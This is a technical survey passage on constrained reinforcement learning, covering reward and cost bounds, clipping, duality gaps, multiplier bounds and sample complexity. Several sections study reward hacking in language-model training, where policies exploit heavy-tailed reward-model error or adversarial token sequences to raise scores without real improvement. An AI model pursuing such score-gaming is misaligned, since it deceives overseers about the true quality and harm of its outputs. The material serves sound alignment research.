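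Their theory also shows how loose a natural bound can be. With per-step costs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, discounted costs can again reach 100. The method discourages large multipliers by adding λ²/(2β) to the multiplier's objective. When the method converges, the shortfall in its (entropy-regularised) return is at most 100²β/4, or 2,500β, so guaranteeing a shortfall below 1 requires β below 0.0004. But the guarantee on constraint violation weakens as β shrinks. Suppose some policy meets the threshold with a margin of 1, and its return is 10 below the upper limit on returns. At β = 0.0004, the guarantee then allows a violation of about 158, which exceeds the maximum possible discounted cost of 100.

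Hardware limits are another source of natural bounds. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) model networks with fixed maximum transmit power and bandwidth. These networks also have data queues and delay limits, so one system can mix bounded and unbounded signals. Neither of the paper's two case studies, a drone swarm and a post-disaster emergency network, documents a network in service.

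### Signals without a bound

Queueing and inventory problems are the standard examples of unbounded costs. In their numerical experiments, Chen and colleagues used a scheduling problem with an overflow cost and a holding cost that grows with the number of waiting customers. Because these costs are bounded below, policies based only on the current state do as well as policies that use the whole history.

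A real router or waiting room has finite capacity, which limits the length of its queue, but arrivals are lost when it is full. Unless these losses have their own cost, an agent can meet a limit on delay by letting the queue overflow.

Many control problems penalise the squared distance from a planned path. The cost for a drone 10 metres off course is 100 times the cost for one 1 metre off, and it is unbounded unless something limits how far the drone can drift. Financial losses are similar. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits and losses are heavy-tailed.

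Language models usually learn from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of responses. Its raw score has no fixed range. Strictly, the score still has a maximum, because a model with a limited context can read only finitely many texts. But Kwa and colleagues note that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences, so nobody can find the maximum by checking them all. They therefore call a score heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its actual range.

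### Bounds that designers impose

Researchers training agents on Atari games used the change in score as the reward, clipped to between −1 and 1. This let them use the same learning parameters across games with very different scores, but gains of 10 and 1,000 points then produced the same reward. Pop-Art, a method from 2016, instead rescaled the learning targets using their running mean and spread. This kept large rewards larger than small ones but did not put a fixed bound on the rewards.

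In a constrained problem, rescaling the costs requires rescaling the threshold by the same factor. Dividing the costs by 10 but leaving the threshold unchanged makes the constraint ten times looser.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several reward transformations for language models. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO and had another language model judge how often its responses beat those it gave before this training. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

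| Reward used in training | Range | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | No fixed limits | 0.1% |
| Score standardised by its running mean and standard deviation | No fixed limits | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | Limits move with the mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | Bounded above only | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 0 to 1 | 67.0% |
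| Sigmoid of the score minus a reference response's score | 0 to 1 | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because the limits followed the running mean, so the upper limit rose with the scores. In a separate test, a fixed upper limit on the score reduced the damage.

Fu and colleagues also prove that the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)² if every per-token reward is below 1 in absolute value. The sigmoid ensures this for the score but not for the whole reward, because training also subtracts a multiple of log(π/π₀) at each token. Here π and π₀ are the current and starting models' probabilities for that token, and the subtracted term has no fixed limit.

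Ending an episode early also imposes a bound. Suppose each collision by a delivery robot has a cost of 1, and training episodes stop at the first collision, so no episode's cost exceeds 1. If a route has no collisions on half of all full shifts and four on the other half, its expected cost over a full shift is 2, but the average cost recorded in training is only 0.5, so the route appears safe under a threshold of 0.6. The recorded figure is correct only if the deployed robot also stops at its first collision.

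### What clipping changes

Clipping costs can reverse which action is best and make an unsafe policy look feasible. Suppose a warehouse robot chooses between a fast ramp and a slow aisle. Each trip down the aisle causes minor scrapes, with a cost of 1. The ramp usually has no cost, but one trip in 1,000 ends in an accident with a cost of 8,000, so its expected cost is 8 per trip. If the designer caps the cost of each trip at 10, the ramp's expected cost falls to 0.01. The ramp then looks safer than the aisle and appears to satisfy any limit on expected cost between 0.01 and 8, although it actually violates it.

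| | Ramp | Aisle |
|---|---|---|
| Return | 10 | 6 |
| True expected cost | 8 | 1 |
| Expected cost after capping | 0.01 | 1 |

If the objective is return minus cost, the aisle is better, by 5 to 2. After capping, the ramp appears better, by 9.99 to 5.

Now suppose the expected cost must not exceed a threshold of 2. The best policy takes the ramp one time in seven, which gives a return of about 6.6 and a cost of exactly 2. With capped costs, always taking the ramp appears feasible and has the highest return. The measured cost never exceeds the threshold, so the multiplier stays at zero and the learning curves show full compliance, even though the policy's true expected cost is four times the threshold.

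For a cap K, the hidden part of the cost is

E[c] − E[min(c, K)] = E[(c − K)₊],

where (c − K)₊ is the amount above the cap, or zero if there is none. For the ramp this is 7.99. A designer who knew this figure could subtract it from the threshold to make the constraint safe again. Here, however, the new threshold would be negative, and no policy would appear feasible.

Clipping hides danger when it caps high costs or raises very negative rewards to a floor. Capping high rewards may lead to a worse policy, but it does not make an unsafe policy look feasible. Kwa and colleagues warn that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

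Designers clip costs because estimating the mean of an unclipped cost can take far more data. The ramp's cost is bounded by 8,000, and estimating its mean to within 0.5 with 95% confidence takes about 470 million trips under Hoeffding's inequality. If the largest possible cost is a million, it takes 7.4 trillion. Capping the cost at 10 reduces this to about 740 trips, but they estimate the mean of the capped cost rather than the actual cost. A designer who knows the variance, here about 64,000, can use Chebyshev's inequality instead and needs only about 5.1 million trips without clipping.

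### Assumed bounds in language-model alignment

Papers on constrained alignment usually assume bounded scores. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets its update parameters in proportion to the largest reward. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) assume that the reward r and cost c satisfy |r| ≤ R and |c| ≤ C for every prompt and response, where R and C are constants. Their method leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several responses and picks the one with the highest r − λc, after choosing λ on a small set of prompts.

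Their theorem limits the error in λ, but the limit depends exponentially on R and C. Let Λ be the largest multiplier considered, β the weight on staying close to the original model, and K the number of sampled responses per prompt. One term in the error is

C exp(4(R + ΛC)/β) / (2√K).

With R = C = β = 1, Λ = 2 and the paper's 20 responses per prompt, the error term from sampling responses is about 18,000. With these values, the theorem applies only if the total error is below 1, so it provides no guarantee. Reducing the sampling term to 0.1 would take about 670 billion responses per prompt. The actual bounds are wider than assumed here, since one of the paper's experiments used a cost threshold of −4, which requires C to be at least 4.

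In their tests with 2,000 calibration prompts, the chosen λ still kept the average learned cost below the threshold on held-out prompts, and smaller values did not. The theorem's bound is far too loose at this sample size, so the evidence for the method is this experiment.

### Heavy-tailed error in reward models

A reward model's score U can be written as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. To limit the damage from X, designers penalise the policy for moving away from the original language model. The usual penalty is the KL divergence,

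KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)),

where Q is the original distribution over responses and P is the new one. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Some policies then achieve an arbitrarily high expected score at almost no KL cost while being no more useful than the original model. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

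The proof works by moving a little probability to responses with extreme scores. Suppose the original model's scores exceed any level x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³, which gives a mean of 1.5. For one large x, a new policy raises the probability of exceeding x to 10/x and otherwise behaves as before. If x = 1,000, the new policy produces extreme responses 1% of the time, its expected score is about 16.5, and its KL divergence is 0.15. If x = 1,000,000, the expected score is still about 16.5, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. Replacing 10 with a large enough number makes the expected score as high as desired, and the KL divergence still falls to zero as x grows.

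This does not work with light tails. If the original probability of exceeding x is e⁻ˣ, the same change has a KL divergence of about 10, however large x is. Extreme responses are originally so rare that making them more likely always carries a substantial penalty.

If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the original model must have nearly the same average V. The score can therefore rise without limit while the true value barely changes. If V and X are both light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty instead makes the average true value grow without limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a similar progression when only the highest-scoring outcomes are kept. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

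The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to lead to both a high score and a high KL divergence, which may leave room for real improvement. They expect worse results from systems that hold the KL divergence near a fixed target, because making rare errors more extreme then raises the score with less added KL divergence than improving ordinary responses does.

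They also tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Scores from one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, were approximately normal across 16,000 responses from a chat model. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. Using the best sequence they found 1% of the time would raise the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it does not rule out heavy tails.

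Light tails are not enough if the error in the score depends on the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact for responses with V above 1 or below −1, and has normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for the rest. The score is unbiased, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1 and large positive noise. The average V of the selected responses therefore stays below 1 however strict the selection, instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues also use this kind of dependence to explain why strong optimisation of a reward model reduced true quality in earlier experiments, even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

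### Alternatives to the KL penalty

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more strongly. The order-2 version is

D₂(P‖Q) = log Σ P(y)²/Q(y).

In the example with tail 1/x³, this divergence rises from 11.5 at x = 1,000 to 18.4 at x = 1,000,000, so the penalty grows as responses become more extreme, whereas the KL penalty falls. If the scores have standard deviation σ under the original model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in expected score to σ√(exp(D₂) − 1). Zhang and colleagues prove a similar limit for a family of heavy-tailed distributions whose tails are lighter than any power law.

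The researchers made the reward tails heavy on purpose, because open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They raised the absolute value of each score to a power of up to 10 and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then tracked scores from a stronger reward model used only for evaluation. These scores rose and then fell sharply with a KL penalty, whereas they usually rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where a policy attacked a reward model by generating token sequences that did not have to make sense as text. This test is closer to a real failure because the extreme scores came from the reward model's own weaknesses.

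*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) studies systems that generate several responses and select one by its score. It assumes a bounded true reward and rescales the learned score to lie between 0 and 1. Tails still matter when rewards are bounded, but a "heavy" tail here means that many responses score close to the maximum. In the paper's model, a response scores within u of the maximum with probability u^(1/κ). For u = 0.01, this probability is one in 100 million when κ = 0.25 and about 32% when κ = 4.

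Their analysis favours choosing the top-scored response when high scores are rare and using a more cautious rule when they are common, because choosing the top score may then select for errors in the score. Their method estimates κ for each prompt and adjusts the rule accordingly. It outperformed fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests.

### Bounded scores and true harm

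Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward function prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because the expected score cannot grow without limit. But the bound applies only to the score, so a cost model that gives every response a number between −1 and 1 can give the same number to an insult and to working instructions for a weapon.

Suppose h is the true harm and c the learned cost, in the same units. Then

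E[h] = E[c] + E[h − c],

and a constraint on E[c] does not limit the second term. That term may be small for the original model and large after training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

The same divergence that limits the gain in score also limits this error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |h − c| under the new policy is at most √(exp(D₂)) times its root-mean-square value under the original model. A factor of this form appears in the analysis by Hsu and colleagues. When the policy picks the top-scored of 20 responses, the factor is at most about 3.2. The bound is useful if the error under the original model is known to be small. If that error is usually zero but reaches 7,990 once in 1,000 responses, as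 with the capped ramp cost, its root-mean-square value is about 253 and the bound on the average error under the new policy is about 810.

Different measures of harm can also give different results for the same system. Chittepu and colleagues found that scores from learned reward and cost models changed clearly as λ increased, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected responses hardly changed. They attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. They therefore recommend using the learned models to check the constraint. This is reasonable for the constraint as written, but it does not establish how closely the learned cost tracks actual harm.

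## What a strictly feasible policy guarantees

A strictly feasible policy bounds the optimal multipliers, and primal-dual algorithms rely on that bound. Strict feasibility (Slater's condition) matters for the duality gap only in irregular infinite problems, although papers often cite it as the reason the gap is zero.

### The multiplier bound

Let π̄ be a policy that meets the threshold with margin ξ > 0, so that C(π̄) ≤ d − ξ. The dual function D(λ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is at least as large as the Lagrangian of π̄:

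D(λ) ≥ R(π̄) − λ (C(π̄) − d) ≥ R(π̄) + λξ.

Now let λ be the optimal multiplier λ*. If the duality gap is zero, D(λ*) equals the optimal return R*, and rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (R* − R(π̄)) / ξ.

For the delivery robot, the service corridor policy has a return of 6 and a margin of 0.4, and the optimal return is 8. The bound is (8 − 6)/0.4 = 5, which equals the optimal multiplier. A safe policy with a lower return can give a looser bound. If the robot could also stay parked, with no deliveries and no collisions, that policy would have a return of 0 and a margin of 0.6, and the bound would be 8/0.6, or about 13.3.

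The same bound follows from the multiplier's role as a measure of how sensitive the optimum is to the constraint. Boyd and Vandenberghe show in *Convex Optimization* that tightening a constraint by ξ worsens the optimum by at least λ*ξ. Since π̄ still satisfies the tightened constraint, the optimum worsens by at most R* − R(π̄), so λ*ξ ≤ R* − R(π̄).

With several constraints, the margins act as weights:

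Σᵢ λᵢ* (dᵢ − Cᵢ(π̄)) ≤ R* − R(π̄).

*Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) uses this form for general convex problems. Every term in the sum is nonnegative, so each multiplier has its own bound. Suppose the corridor also leaves 50 watt-hours of the robot's battery budget unused, and the optimal return is still 8. The collision multiplier is then at most 5 and the battery multiplier at most 2/50 = 0.04.

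The optimal return is usually unknown, but Chen and colleagues point out that any upper bound on it can be used instead. One such bound is the best return without the constraint. For the robot this is 10, which gives a multiplier bound of (10 − 6)/0.4 = 10. If the objective always lies between −F and F, the numerator is at most 2F, so *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (2019) uses the bound 2F/ξ. These multiplier bounds rely on both standard assumptions, because bounded rewards limit the numerator and Slater's condition keeps the denominator above zero.

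The inequality D(λ) ≥ R(π̄) + λξ holds for every multiplier, so the dual function must eventually rise, at an average rate of at least ξ. Since it is also convex, it reaches its minimum at some finite λ. Nearly optimal multipliers are bounded too, because D(λ) ≤ V implies λ ≤ (V − R(π̄))/ξ. *On distributed convex optimization under inequality and equality constraints* (2010) proves this second bound for convex problems. *An approximate dual subgradient algorithm for multi-agent non-convex optimization* (2010) shows that strict feasibility bounds the optimal multipliers even without convexity. If there is a duality gap, the dual value replaces R* in the bound on optimal multipliers.

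### Why algorithms need a bounded interval

The policy step trains on the combined reward r − λc, whose range grows with λ. Many methods therefore keep the multiplier λ in an interval [0, Λ] by moving it back to the nearest end whenever an update takes it outside. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, the combined reward then lies between −Λ and 1, and the step-size arguments for bounded rewards apply.

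If the multiplier's interval is too short, the constraint is ineffective. With Λ = 4, the robot's Lagrangian is at least 8.4 in the lobby and at most 7.6 in the corridor for every multiplier the algorithm can reach, so the robot always uses the lobby and exceeds the collision threshold by 0.4.

The interval also has to extend some way past λ*. Convergence proofs typically show that the averaged policy π satisfies

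R* − R(π) + λ (C(π) − d) ≤ δ for every λ in [0, Λ],

where the error δ shrinks as training continues. Suppose π violates the constraint by x > 0.

1. Setting λ = Λ gives R* − R(π) + Λx ≤ δ.
2. With a zero gap, R* = D(λ*) ≥ R(π) − λ*x, so R* − R(π) ≥ −λ*x.
3. Combining the two gives x ≤ δ/(Λ − λ*).

For the robot, Λ = 10 limits the violation to δ/5, Λ = 5.1 limits it to 10δ, and Λ = 5 does not limit it.

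In *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021) let each multiplier go up to 2/(ξ(1 − γ)). With per-step rewards between 0 and 1, this is twice the largest value the multiplier bound permits. For γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, each multiplier can range from 0 to 200. Chen and colleagues instead add a constant to their bound on λ*. Their bound on constraint violation is inversely proportional to this constant, but a larger constant allows larger updates, so they advise against making it too large.

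Other dual methods also depend on the multiplier bound. *Approximate Primal Solutions and Rate Analysis in Dual Subgradient Methods* (2007) uses it to bound the constraint violation of averaged solutions after every iteration, with a constant step size. In *Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Process with Linear Convergence*, Gladin, Rudenko and colleagues (2022) use a cutting-plane method, which starts from a bounded region containing the optimal multipliers and repeatedly cuts part of it away.

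Bisection is the simplest such method when there is one constraint. For the robot with the parked option, the starting interval is [0, 13.3]. At the midpoint, 6.7, the best policy is the corridor, whose cost is below the threshold, so λ* lies in the lower half. Ten such steps narrow the interval to a width of about 0.013.

### Example A: two actions

Three small examples show what can happen without a strictly feasible policy. Each has a single state, and all rewards, costs and thresholds are per step. Discounting would multiply them all by 1/(1 − γ) and leave the Lagrange multipliers unchanged.

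In the first example, the agent has two actions, fast and slow. Fast has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and slow has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.2. If the agent plays fast with probability p, its expected reward is p and its expected cost is 0.2 + 0.8p.

With a threshold of 0.5, the best feasible policy plays fast with probability 0.375, for an expected reward of 0.375. The dual function is the larger of 1 − 0.5λ and 0.3λ, and its minimum is also 0.375, at λ* = 1.25. Always playing slow is strictly feasible with a margin of 0.3, so the multiplier bound is 0.375/0.3 = 1.25, which again equals λ*.

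As in the patrol example, the optimal multiplier alone does not determine the policy, because at λ* the two actions are equally good. Complementary slackness adds the missing condition that a constraint with a positive multiplier must hold with equality. Setting 0.2 + 0.8p equal to 0.5 gives p = 0.375.

When the threshold is 0.2, only the policy that always plays slow is feasible, and it meets the threshold exactly. The optimal reward is 0. The dual function is now the larger of 1 − 0.8λ and 0, so its minimum is also 0 and the duality gap is still zero. But every λ from 1.25 upwards attains this minimum, so the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded.

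No policy has a cost below this threshold, so with exact costs the multiplier never falls during training. If the agent must also explore by playing fast at least 1% of the time, its cost is at least 0.208, and the multiplier rises at every update.

With a threshold of 0.1, no policy is feasible. Once λ exceeds 1.25, slow is the better action and the dual function equals −0.1λ, which falls without limit as λ grows. A primal-dual method therefore keeps raising the multiplier. Any negative dual value proves infeasibility here, because the dual function is an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy and no policy has a negative reward.

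### Example B: no finite multiplier is large enough

Now let the action be any number a from 0 to 1, with reward √a, cost a and threshold 0. Only a = 0 is feasible, so the optimal reward is 0.

For a given multiplier, the agent maximises √a − λa. When λ is at least 1/2, the best action is a = 1/(4λ²), and the dual function is

D(λ) = 1/(2λ) − 1/(4λ) = 1/(4λ).

D(λ) approaches 0 as λ grows, so the duality gap is zero, but D(λ) is positive at every finite λ, so no optimal multiplier exists. At λ = 10 the agent chooses a = 0.0025, and at λ = 100 it chooses a = 0.000025. Every finite multiplier leaves a small violation because the reward per unit of cost, 1/√a, grows without limit as a approaches 0.

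With a positive threshold d, the action a = 0 becomes strictly feasible and the optimal multiplier is 1/(2√d), which is 5 for d = 0.01 and 50 for d = 0.0001. In example A, the optimal multiplier is 1.25 for every threshold strictly between 0.2 and 1. The optimal multiplier can therefore be large when the margin is small, but it is not always. An algorithm that sets its interval for the multiplier from the margin alone has to allow for large multipliers in both cases, so its guarantee requires more data.

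### Example C: a duality gap of 1

The third example keeps the actions, costs and threshold of example B but changes the reward to 1 for every a above 0. At a = 0 the reward is still 0, so the optimal reward is 0.

For a > 0 the Lagrangian is 1 − λa, which approaches 1 as a approaches 0, however large λ is. The dual function, the least upper bound of the Lagrangian, therefore equals 1 for every λ. The dual value is 1 and the true optimum is 0, so the gap is 1. The reward and the cost both lie between 0 and 1 in this example, so bounded rewards alone do not guarantee a zero gap.

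The duality gap comes from a jump at d = 0 in the curve v(d), the best return available at threshold d. The agent can earn a reward of 1 at any positive threshold but nothing at threshold 0. In a problem with one constraint and bounded signals, the dual value equals the limit of v as d approaches the threshold from above, so the gap is the size of the jump. Example B has no jump because its curve, √d, is continuous, but the slope is infinite at d = 0, so no finite multiplier attains the dual value.

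| Example | Strictly feasible policy | Duality gap | Optimal multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0.5 | Yes | 0 | Only 1.25 |
| A, threshold 0.2 | No | 0 | Every λ ≥ 1.25 |
| A, threshold 0.1 | No, and none feasible | Not meaningful | None |
| B, threshold 0 | No | 0 | None |
| C, threshold 0 | No | 1 | Every λ ≥ 0 |

A zero duality gap, the existence of an optimal multiplier and a bounded set of optimal multipliers are thus different properties. In example C, every multiplier is optimal for the dual problem, but the dual optimal value differs from the primal one.

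### Finite problems: linear-programming duality

When states and actions are finite, the CMDP is a linear program over occupancy measures. Every linear program has a dual, which here has one variable φ(s) for each state and one multiplier λᵢ for each constraint:

minimise Σₛ ρ(s) φ(s) + Σᵢ λᵢ dᵢ

subject to φ(s) ≥ r(s,a) − Σᵢ λᵢ cᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) φ(s′) for every s and a, and λᵢ ≥ 0,

where the last sum in the constraint runs over s′. For fixed multipliers, the smallest φ that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal value function for the combined reward r − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ. The objective then equals D(λ), so the linear-programming dual and the Lagrangian dual are the same problem.

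Boyd and Vandenberghe give the general theorem that a linear program and its dual have equal values unless both are infeasible. The dual of a finite CMDP is always feasible, since λ = 0 and the value function of the unconstrained problem satisfy all its inequalities, so the gap is zero whenever some policy is feasible. If no policy is feasible, the dual value falls without limit, as in example A at threshold 0.1. Linear-programming duality also ensures that an optimal multiplier exists whenever the CMDP is feasible, so example B cannot occur in a finite problem.

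Strong duality holds in all finite CMDPs, and finite problems need Slater's condition only for the multiplier bound. Chen and colleagues cite Theorem 3.6 of Altman's 1999 textbook for the general duality result. Zeng and colleagues cite the same theorem but state the result under Slater's condition, which is also true but can obscure the fact that duality holds without it.

For countably many states, the linear-programming approach requires extra conditions. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves that the gap is zero if either the process is transient or a Lyapunov function (a weight on states that controls the total cost still to come) satisfies a uniform condition. Altman also approximates the optimal value by solving problems with finitely many states, and this approximation needs no Slater-type condition.

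Without strict feasibility, the optimal multipliers of a finite problem can still be very large. Suppose a computer stores the action in examples B and C as a multiple of 1/N. Both problems are then finite and have a zero duality gap, but the smallest optimal multiplier is √N in example B and N in example C. For N = 10,000, these are 100 and 10,000. An algorithm that caps the multiplier at 100 therefore excludes every optimal multiplier in example C, and the smallest dual value it can reach is 0.99, although the true optimum is 0.

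A primal-dual method can still work without slack if its interval extends past an optimal multiplier. In example A at threshold 0.2, any interval that reaches beyond 1.25 is long enough in principle. But the interval is hard to choose in advance, because the usual formula divides by the slack, which is zero.

### Compact sets and continuous signals

In infinite problems, continuity and compactness can rule out a jump even when no policy is strictly feasible. The proof starts with thresholds slightly above d that shrink towards d, and an optimal occupancy measure for each.

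1. If the set of occupancy measures is compact, some subsequence converges to another valid occupancy measure.
2. If the cost is continuous and bounded, the cost of the limit is at most d, so the limit is feasible at the original threshold.
3. If the reward is continuous and bounded, the return of the limit equals the limit of the returns.

The optimum at d is therefore at least as large as the limit of the nearby optima, so the curve has no jump there and the gap is zero.

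The argument works without full continuity, as long as rewards never drop suddenly and costs never jump upwards in the limit. Example C violates the reward condition because the actions 1/n converge to 0, but the reward drops from 1 to 0 in the limit.

*Convex Duality and Optimality Conditions* (Iancu, 2025) gives the corresponding theorem for convex programs with finitely many variables. If the functions are closed (a weak form of continuity) and the feasible points with objective values above any given level form a compact set, the duality gap is zero and an optimal solution exists. The theorem does not guarantee an optimal multiplier, and example B has none even though it meets both conditions.

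A continuous reward and cost do not guarantee a zero duality gap when the action set is not compact. In one of Iancu's examples, rewritten as a reward problem, an action is two numbers, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. The reward is 1 − e⁻ˣ, the cost is x²/y and the threshold is 0. Only x = 0 is feasible, with a reward of 0. But x = 10 and y = 1,000,000 give a reward of 0.99995 at a cost of 0.0001, and a larger y reduces the cost further. The dual value is 1, so the duality gap is 1.

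Gladin and colleagues write that strong duality can be derived from the compactness and convexity of the set of occupancy measures. This is correct in their setting, which has finitely many states and actions, but not in general. In example C, the occupancy measures are the probability distributions over [0, 1], which also form a compact convex set under the usual (weak) notion of convergence, but there is still a duality gap because the reward is discontinuous.

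Dufour and Genadot's result for undiscounted problems assumes conditions of this kind as well as Slater's condition. They note that Altman's book and other earlier work on the same criterion do not require Slater's condition.

### What strict feasibility adds

The duality gap in example C disappears once a strictly feasible policy exists, even though the reward is still discontinuous. If the threshold rises from 0 to 0.001, the action a = 0.001 earns a reward of 1, the dual value is also 1, and λ* = 0. This is consistent with the zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues, which does not require continuous rewards.

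If a strictly feasible policy exists, the threshold d is not at the left end of the curve v(d), so a line with a finite slope touches the curve at d. A vertical line would mean that every policy has a cost of at least d, which is impossible if one policy has a lower cost. Iancu uses the same geometry for convex programs.

The curve is concave only because occupancy measures from a single transition model can be mixed. If the model is uncertain, a duality gap can remain even when a strictly feasible policy exists.

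For CMDPs with bounded signals, the connection between slack and bounded multipliers also runs in the other direction: if the optimal multipliers exist and form a bounded set, some policy must be strictly feasible. Suppose none is. Because the achievable cost vectors form a convex set, there are then non-negative weights wᵢ, not all zero, such that

Σᵢ wᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ) ≥ 0 for every policy π.

Adding any positive multiple of these weights to an optimal set of multipliers cannot raise the Lagrangian of any policy, so the new multipliers are also optimal and the set of optimal multipliers is unbounded. Example A at threshold 0.2 has one constraint, with weight 1, which is why every multiplier above 1.25 remains optimal. Gauvin (1977), in *A necessary and sufficient regularity condition to have bounded multipliers*, gives an exact condition for bounded multipliers in general nonconvex programs.

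If one of several constraints has no slack, the multipliers on the others can still be bounded. Suppose the robot's collision threshold is 0.2, so that only the corridor is feasible, and the corridor leaves 50 watt-hours of the battery budget unused. The weighted inequality still holds, with a zero in place of the collision margin. The corridor is now the optimal policy, so the right-hand side, R* − R(π̄), is also zero. The inequality therefore places no limit on the collision multiplier but requires the battery multiplier to be zero.

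## How small slack slows learning and weakens guarantees

The smaller the slack, the more data a learning algorithm may need before it can guarantee zero violation. Vaswani and colleagues calculated how much more for problems with S states, A actions, one constraint, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. The transition probabilities are unknown, but the learner has a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The learner must find, with high probability, a policy whose return is within ε of the best feasible return.

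If the policy may also exceed the threshold by up to ε, about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

simulator calls are enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An unconstrained problem needs just as many. If the policy may not exceed the threshold at all, the number rises to about

SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²),

and no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

The second number divided by the first is 1/((1 − γ)ζ)², the square of the multiplier bound. For γ = 0.99, the multiplier bound is 100/ζ and the ratio is 10⁴/ζ². At this γ, a slack of 10 is 10% of the range of discounted costs, and a slack of 0.1 is 0.1%. The table compares the two numbers for ε = 1.

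| | Slack 10 | Slack 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier bound | 10 | 1,000 |
| Calls per state-action pair, violation up to 1 allowed | 1 million | 1 million |
| Calls per state-action pair, no violation allowed | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Ratio | 100 | 1 million |

At a million calls per second, a problem with 1,000 state-action pairs would take about 17 minutes if small violations are allowed. If no violations are allowed, it would take about 28 hours with a slack of 10 and 32 years with a slack of 0.1.

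### Why small errors in cost matter

Vaswani and colleagues explain the difference with a choice between two actions. In cost form, with γ = 0.99, the risky action has a return of 100 and a cost of d + ζ, and the safe action has a return of 0 and a cost of d − ζ. The best policy takes each action half the time, for a return of 50.

Suppose the learner knows everything except the cost of the safe action, which it overestimates by 0.01. To meet the threshold according to its estimates, it has to play the safe action more often. With a slack of 10, the probability of playing the safe action rises from 0.5 to 0.50025, which lowers the return by 0.025. With a slack of 0.1, the probability rises to 0.526 and the return falls by 2.6.

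If the learner instead underestimates the cost by 0.01, it plays the safe action too rarely. With a slack of 0.1, the policy's true cost exceeds the threshold by about 0.005. This is acceptable if violations up to ε = 1 are allowed, but not if the violation must be zero.

In general, overestimating the cost by a small amount e lowers the return by about e/(4(1 − γ)ζ). To keep this loss below ε when no violations are allowed, the learner must know the cost to an accuracy of order ε(1 − γ)ζ. An accuracy of order ε is enough when small violations are allowed. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so replacing ε by ε(1 − γ)ζ in the formula that allows small violations gives the formula that allows none.

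The lower-bound proof extends this idea to SA + 1 nearly identical CMDPs. In all but one, a single action keeps the agent in a rewarding state slightly longer than the alternatives do. The extra reward is far below ε, so an unconstrained learner could ignore it. But the action also makes the constraint slightly easier to satisfy, which lets the optimal policy visit the rewarding state more often and magnifies the difference in return by a factor of order 1/((1 − γ)ζ). A learner that must be nearly optimal without any violation therefore has to test every action accurately enough to find the better one.

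Some problems with small slack are easier. In example A of the previous section, the optimal multiplier stays at 1.25 as the slack shrinks. Overestimating the cost of the slow action lowers the reward by at most 1.25 times the error, as long as the error is smaller than the slack. Otherwise, the problem will look infeasible.

### Constraint tightening

Algorithms usually reach zero violation by training against a lower threshold, d − Δ, which leaves room for an error of up to Δ in the policy's cost.

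Tightening lowers the best achievable return, and the slack limits by how much. Let π̄ be a policy with the full margin ζ. Following the optimal policy with probability 1 − Δ/ζ and π̄ with probability Δ/ζ costs at most d − Δ. The loss in return is therefore at most

(Δ/ζ)(R* − R(π̄)).

The delivery robot has a threshold of 0.6 and a slack of 0.4. The last column uses the multiplier bound based on the best unconstrained return, which is 10.

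| Tightening Δ | Best return | Slack left | Multiplier bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| 0.3 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 40 |
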